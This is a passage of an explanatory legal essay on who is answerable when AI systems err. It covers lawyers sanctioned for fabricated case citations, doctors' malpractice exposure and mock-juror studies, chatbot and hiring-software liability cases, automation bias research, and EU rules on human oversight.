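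The Directive addresses some of these concerns. A claimant has to present a plausible case before getting any documents from the company, judges can order measures to keep trade secrets confidential, and the company can rebut every presumption. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A small software company can also agree with a larger customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from it for compensation paid to claimants.

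The complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Nobody knows yet how much difficulty is "excessive", and Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, which may conflict with the Directive. Companies will also have to guess how much safety the public may expect from a chatbot, although manufacturers of new machines have faced that problem before.

The July break-in has revived debate in the European Parliament over the withdrawn directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, says the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI systems by risk, already provides a full rulebook. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their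 own.

Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act sets safety requirements and fines but does not compensate victims. The Act does support product liability claims, since breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that a product is defective. But the EU has delayed a core part of the Act, and until those rules apply, claimants cannot use a breach of them to prove their case.

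## Professionals and businesses that rely on AI

A professional or business usually comes between an AI developer and the person its system harms. A solicitor files the draft, a radiologist reads the scan that the software flagged, or an airline puts a chatbot on its website. They did not build the system and often cannot explain how it reached its answer, but the law seldom requires them to. Their control comes from their role, and they are responsible for an output because they adopted it as their own work or had the right to supervise whoever or whatever produced it.

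### Lawyers and invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names, reference numbers and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first instance to attract wide attention, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting fake cases generated by ChatGPT and then standing by them.

England's High Court set out the lawyer's duty in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Sarah Forey, a barrister in training, had drafted and signed a claim that a London council should have given a man temporary housing. It cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had instructed her sent it. A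 judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

Forey denied using AI, and the judge said he could not determine whether she had. He found her conduct improper anyway, because she had put the cases into a court document without caring whether they existed. She was responsible for the document because she signed it, however the text was produced.

The High Court then held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or arguing a case. A lawyer who relies on research someone else did with AI has the same duty, just as a solicitor must check a trainee's work. In a second case before the same judges, a solicitor suing a Qatari bank had cited 18 non-existent cases from his client's research. He had full control over what he filed, even though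 he had no control over how the client did the research.

The sanctions depend on the lawyer's state of mind. A lawyer who carelessly fails to check may have to pay the other side's resulting costs and will probably be referred to the regulator. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The judges thought Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because the facts would be hard to settle in a summary hearing.

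Within the law centre, the blame fell on the supervisor, who had authority over the work. The paralegal who sent the "cosmetic errors" email had passed every query to him or to Forey and done as they told her, and the judges found her blameless. The supervisor had approved the email after changing only "me" and "I" to "we", and his counsel accepted that he should have seen how serious the matter was. In future cases the court will also ask what heads of chambers and managing partners did to prevent such errors.

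California's first published ruling on the problem was *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs and then ran the text through Claude, Gemini and Grok to check it. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and ordered him to send the ruling to his client, as McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025) reports. The court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", so lawyers cannot leave the check to other chatbots.

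The court also refused to make Mostafavi pay the other side's legal fees. According to a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations may now lose money too. Mostafavi's opponents did nothing wrong and had not adopted the fake citations, but they were well placed to catch them.

### Doctors and the standard of care

A lawyer can look up a case cited by an AI system in a few minutes, but a doctor often cannot check an AI system's advice this way. Advice about one patient's dose is a prediction, and published sources cannot confirm whether it is right.

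A doctor is negligent if the treatment falls below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor in that field would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses usually tell the court what that standard is. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is generally not negligent, even if other doctors disagree.

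American courts also apply the learned-intermediary rule, which developed in prescription drug cases. A drug company must normally warn the doctor rather than the patient, and the doctor decides whether the drug suits the patient. If the warning was adequate, the patient cannot sue the company for failing to warn and may have a claim only against the doctor. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), which gave the rule its name, the company lost because it had not properly warned doctors that its drug could damage patients' eyesight.

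Developers of diagnostic software will probably want the same protection. A developer that told doctors its software misses one early tumour in twenty could argue that the doctors were responsible for allowing for that risk. This argument makes sense for a drug, because the doctor may know that the patient has an allergy or a weak heart, but it makes less sense for the software, because the warning does not help the doctor work out which patients have a tumour it missed. A developer whose chatbot advises patients directly cannot make the argument, because there is no intermediary.

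Many doctors expect to bear the whole responsibility for decisions they make with AI. The title of *It's still 100% on me* (2026) quotes a prescribing physician, and other physicians in the study worried about how a malpractice court would treat an AI tool's recommendation. Almost all of them wanted to keep writing detailed notes that could later serve as evidence of proper care, even when they agreed with the tool.

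Doctors have reason to worry when an AI tool recommends something unusual. If the patient is harmed, they have either departed from standard care by following the advice or rejected advice that was right. Some legal scholars predicted in 2019 that the law would push doctors to ignore unorthodox advice, even when it was good.

### What mock jurors think of doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction on American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI tool recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.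 The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. These are the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision and so less risk of liability:

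| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

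In 2020, a doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had advised the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. Among Americans in 2023, both effects were in the same direction but much smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points.

Doctors who follow unorthodox AI advice face little of the predicted penalty. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the German physicians thought it as reasonable as the standard one. Doctors run the greatest risk of liability when they overrule the tool to depart from standard care, which seems fair, since both the tool and ordinary practice pointed the other way. But a doctor who sticks to the standard dose against the tool's advice gains little or no protection by doing so.

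These experiments used a single cancer story, and the participants heard no expert witnesses. The hospital in the story had already made the tool routine, so the results do not show whether a hospital lowers its doctors' risk by introducing one.

In another study, 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI software had caught the abnormality, 72.9 per cent found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists could be worse off in this situation than if they had missed the same thing without AI. Penn State reports that participants were more lenient if the software had also missed the abnormality or if they knew the software's error rates.

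In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, members of the same team gave 282 people a case in which the radiologist always reached the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75 per cent found a failure of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent did if the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading is therefore good legal protection, though it takes time that the software was supposed to save.

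### Businesses and the right to control

Agency law makes a business responsible for people who work for it. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent is also an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. A delivery firm is therefore liable for its driver's accidents, while a customer is usually not liable for an independent haulier's.

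The right to control matters here, whether or not the employer uses it. A delivery firm that never checks how its drivers behave is as liable as one that watches them all day. Chang (2026) emphasises in *Algorithm as Agent* that a principal does not lose the right by failing to exercise it.

An AI system is neither an employee nor a contractor, because it is not a legal person and so cannot agree to work for anyone. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

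Air Canada tried to avoid this conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The ruling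 does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound.

The tribunal had almost no information about how the chatbot worked and did not need it to decide the case. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada had chosen or read the chatbot's answer, or could have foreseen it.

Treating AI as an instrument can also help a business. If a bank clerk gives careless advice, the bank is liable, however well it chose and trained the clerk. If the bank's chatbot gives the same advice, a customer who sues in negligence has to prove that the bank itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the chatbot, because software cannot be careless. A careful firm that replaces its clerks with software may therefore be liable less often for the same mistakes. A court could prevent this by asking whether the advice would have been careless if a clerk had given it, but negligence law does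 not clearly require this.

Jurors may widen the gap. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American adults two cases each in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a faked kidnapping call or a loss of data. Of the participants, 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked participants to divide the blame among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the measure used, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. The company therefore did not always take on all of the AI's share, as it would take on an employee's.

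This can cost victims money, because some American states deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, and others make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through software from Workday. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, relying on federal discrimination laws that cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

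In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not recruit candidates. She found that it could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue, so Mobley need not prove intent if the software put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

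The agency theory is awkward to apply because an agent works under its principal's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software scores people. Workday would look like the seller of a database if employers controlled the scoring completely, and like an independent contractor if they had no control over it. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control Workday, because they can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Agency law does not require more than that, since a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's professional judgement.

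Workday relies on similar facts to argue that it should not be liable. It says that customers switch on and configure the features, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. If that is true of a particular employer, it weakens the claim that Workday took part in the decision. But it does not help the employer, which is responsible for its selection methods even if another company supplies them. If Mobley wins, applicants could sue Workday as well as the employer.

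In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In early 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The court let the claim continue, and in June Workday also had to face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

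On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to allow class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

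In discrimination claims over decisions that automated systems materially influenced, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers (such as vendors) and deployers (such as employers) according to how much each was to blame.

### Answerable without being the author

When Mostafavi signed his brief, he became answerable for every quotation in it, including those ChatGPT had made up. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's rule, he was not the author of any passage ChatGPT wrote, so he would have had no copyright claim if another law firm had copied one.

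The Copyright Office does not accept that people become authors of a text by adopting it, while a lawyer's duty to the court depends almost entirely on adoption. The difference is defensible. A court can hold people responsible for a text they signed because they chose to take on that burden, whereas copyright lets an author stop other people from copying without their agreement. The law therefore requires a creative contribution for copyright but only a signature for responsibility. Long before AI, a solicitor who signed a letter written by a trainee was responsible for its contents.

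### Duties that people cannot perform

The strongest objection to control by role is that it can hold people responsible for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, warn of moral "crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Mukherjee and Chang would make enterprises pay for such harms under strict or no-fault schemes, without asking who caused them.

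One reply is that the duty does not demand anything impossible, because professionals can decline to use a tool they cannot check. This is convincing for lawyers. Mostafavi could have looked up 23 quotations in an afternoon, and a lawyer who finds that checking a draft takes longer than writing one can write it without AI.

The reply is much weaker for a doctor in a hospital. In the cancer story, the hospital chose the tool, and its advice was already in the patient's file. Once doctors have seen such advice, they cannot unsee it, and mock jurors blame a radiologist more for missing something if the software caught it. As these tools spread, refusing to use one may fall below the standard of care. Even conscientious doctors may also be poor at spotting the tools' mistakes.

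Hospital management usually decides whether doctors will use an AI tool, and so has the freedom to decline it. It can ask the vendor for error rates, refuse software that its doctors cannot check, and give radiologists time for a second reading. A patient can sue a hospital for its own carelessness in these decisions, and in many legal systems the hospital also pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs. The *Ayinde* judges reasoned similarly when they cleared the paralegal and promised to question managing partners. Doctors should still have to justify their own decisions, but a hospital that gave them a tool they could not check and ten minutes per patient has much more to justify.

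## Reviewers who are present but cannot control

A person has nominal control over an output when they have formal authority over it but lack the time, information or skill to change it. An example is a doctor who signs a treatment plan with only ten minutes per patient and a tool that nobody in the hospital can check. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes US diplomats who described the same problem in UN talks on weapons. The diplomats said that an operator who controls every part of a weapon system exercises little judgement if they are "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes".

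Whether a reviewer has real control depends as much on working conditions as on the reviewer. A clerk who must approve 1,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, so even an expert would approve most of them unread. Moving the person elsewhere in the process does not necessarily help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets its goals and reviews overall results. A human on the loop who monitors forty screens at once may have no more control than the clerk.

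### Automation bias

Reviewers with enough time may still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having reason to doubt it. They may act on bad advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a clean measure of the harm from bad advice, which is how often people abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the machine.

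People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

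### Experiments with doctors

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got accurate advice on every case, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors on three of the six. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9 per cent with accurate advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28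 points.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that compared 223 health professionals' decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice raised the chances of an accurate decision about tenfold, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

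The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. It asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers. The results show that experience gives only partial protection. They do not predict what happens in a clinic, because no hospital would knowingly buy a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

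Doctors can also fail to benefit from a tool that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 US-style generalists and emergency doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

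Other results are more encouraging. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk at a Saudi university, attributes a 27.5-point gain in diagnostic accuracy to training in AI. The figure probably comes from the trial of 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Everyone in that trial had the training, so the gain is better evidence that trained doctors can use AI well than that the training caused the gain.

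### Judges, court reviewers and cadets

Judges seem less deferential than doctors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Some judges outperform such tools, apparently because they use information that the tools lack, while others do worse by departing from the tools' recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

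*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with debt cases that a creditor wins because the debtor never responds. Somebody should still check the creditor's paperwork, for example to confirm that the company suing owns the debt. Across seven such checks, reviewers working alone were right about 88 per cent of the time on average, the AI tool alone about 94 per cent, and reviewers using the tool about 93 per cent. The tool helped reviewers on every check, but reviewers using it were more accurate than the tool alone on only one, whether the creditor's request matched its original complaint. They were also slightly too willing to accept the tool's mistakes.

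In a study of military targeting, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

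The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experiment described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may have taught them to match their trust to the evidence. But the cadets changed their answers less often in general, so some of the difference may reflect confidence in their first judgement. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and kept their answer, which makes it hard to interpret.

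### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer who sometimes catches errors can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer reads every decision and corrects 20 of the errors. The total number of errors still rises if the reviewer wrongly overrides more than 20 of the 950 correct decisions.

| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | Share of the 950 | Wrong decisions after review |
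| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 30 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 40 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 50 |
| 50 | 5.3% | 80 |

With 20 wrong overrides, there are as many wrong decisions as without review, and with 50 there are 60 per cent more. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides less than *ce*/(1 − *e*) of the correct outputs, which is 2.1 per cent here.

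The limit falls as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer still catches 40 per cent of the errors, the limit is 0.4 per cent. The reviewer will probably catch a smaller share, because, as Kahn and colleagues note, earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

Counting errors equally may be the wrong measure. If wrongly refusing a claim does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and the reviewer's 20 catches are all refusals, the review does more good than harm until it causes 200 wrong payments. Reviewers also do better with less to read. Suppose the system flags 100 doubtful decisions, of which 40 are wrong, and the reviewer reads only those. If the reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct decisions, the review will fix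 16 decisions and make 3 correct ones wrong, leaving 37 of all 1,000 decisions wrong. Reading all 1,000 with the same error rates would leave about 78 wrong. The reviewer would also have nearly five minutes for each flagged case instead of 29 seconds.

### When a decision is "based solely" on automation

European data protection law was the first to make much depend on whether a human takes part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This gives companies an incentive to put a person at the end of the process.

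The leading ruling is the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates such scores, but it kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

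The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that Article 22 would be easy to circumvent if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

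Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Under *SCHUFA*, the test is how much the final decision depended on the score, which is much easier to prove than what the bank's clerk was thinking. But lenders who check every application carefully and agree with an excellent score 98 per cent of the time would look much like lenders who check nothing, so courts need other evidence to tell them apart.

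*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws evidence from rulings by national courts and regulators. Human review is not enough if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. In one dispute the paper covers, drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court was not persuaded that Uber's staff had done much more than a symbolic check. Britain has since put a similar idea into statute, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

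### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 mainly penalises the absence of a real reviewer, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is supposed to ensure that there is one. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

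Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely if its design never changes significantly.

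The rule on automation bias will be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can show that a reviewer was biased without knowing the right answer, and that in hiring, for example, the right answer depends on which idea of fairness the reviewer should apply. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on developers when the design of the task and the working conditions cause much of the bias. An on-screen warning may satisfy the duty to make the clerk aware of the bias, but it would not add to the clerk's 29 seconds.

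### The moral crumple zone

Mukherjee and Chang use the phrase "moral crumple zone", which comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who relied on it.

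In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

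*People v. Riad* concerned an ordinary driver. In 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla, with Autopilot on, left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation.

Neither driver fully fits the definition of nominal control, because both could have stopped their cars. The investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The drivers had little reason to stay alert, however, because their cars had driven themselves without trouble for long periods. It is fair to blame people for looking away, but companies know that people with nothing to do stop paying attention. A civil jury can divide the fault between driver and company, as in *Benavides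 v. Tesla*, whereas a criminal court judges only the people whom prosecutors charge.

### Drivers who do not have to watch

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by removing blame from the person in the driving seat. While an authorised car drives itself, that person is a "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of any offence arising from how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the company responsible for the system must answer to the regulator. Under an earlier statute, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car.

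The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. The user must then drive or face prosecution like any other driver, so the law holds users responsible for the driving only after giving them a chance to take control.

A car cannot qualify if it needs somebody to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. Vasquez and Riad would therefore not have had this immunity. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Even then, drivers who use systems like Autopilot will remain responsible for everything the car does, so it will matter a great deal whether they understand which kind of system they have.

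### The case against simply adding a human

Many governments have treated a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that require people to take part in AI-driven decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

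Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight that most of these policies call for, and that the policies give agencies a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval.

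Law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object that lawmakers often add a human without saying what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down, treat people with dignity or take the blame. Each job needs different training and powers, and one person may not be able to do all of them. For example, a reviewer whose job is to slow down deportations should not have a daily quota.

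One could reply that these arguments count against bad review, not all review. The better judges improved on their algorithms, and the court reviewers beat the tool at comparing two documents. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence and does not call for removing every reviewer. But an agency that has never measured its reviewers cannot know whether they resemble the better judges or the worse ones.

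Another reply is that people value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a person made the decision after the AI made suggestions than if the AI decided. This effect was larger than that of a right to appeal, a chance to opt out or an audit for bias. Respondents valued those three features about as much when the AI made more mistakes, which suggests that people want them for more than error correction. The study could not establish the same for the human decision-maker.

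Respect for applicants is a good reason to involve a person only if that person really considers the application. An applicant who prefers a human decision would presumably feel cheated to learn that the human spent 29 seconds on it. Applicants cannot see how carefully their applications are reviewed, so someone else has to check.

*How to Test for Compliance* notes that ordinary compliance testing does not suit a requirement for effective oversight. One test would be to slip decisions with known errors into a reviewer's workload, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-rays. If a reviewer catches 2 errors out of 20, the agency could reduce the workload or improve the information and test again. If the result stays the same, the agency should stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard and should not hold the reviewer responsible for the 18 missed errors.

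## Human control over autonomous weapons

An armed force cannot take back a strike, so the law has to settle how much control people must have before an attack. The question is hardest for autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. No treaty deals with them specifically, but governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons.

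### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013, after the UK government promised that its weapons would always be under human control, the group called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. It thought the promise meant little without a definition of human control, because even someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them is in control in a sense.

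Later that year the group explained that this would require the people who plan and carry out an attack to have adequate information about the target area, the reason a computer suggested the target and the weapon's likely effects. It would also require a person to start the attack by a deliberate act and be accountable for the result.

The words "individual attack" matter because the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. A commander who gave one order to send out a swarm of drones for a month could hardly weigh the civilian harm from each strike. But Article 36 left open how large a single attack can be and how much information is adequate.

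The United States already had a different formula in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials avoid the word "control" because it suggests steering the weapon by hand. A missile that guides itself to a ship may carry out the commander's intention better than one steered by a sailor under stress.

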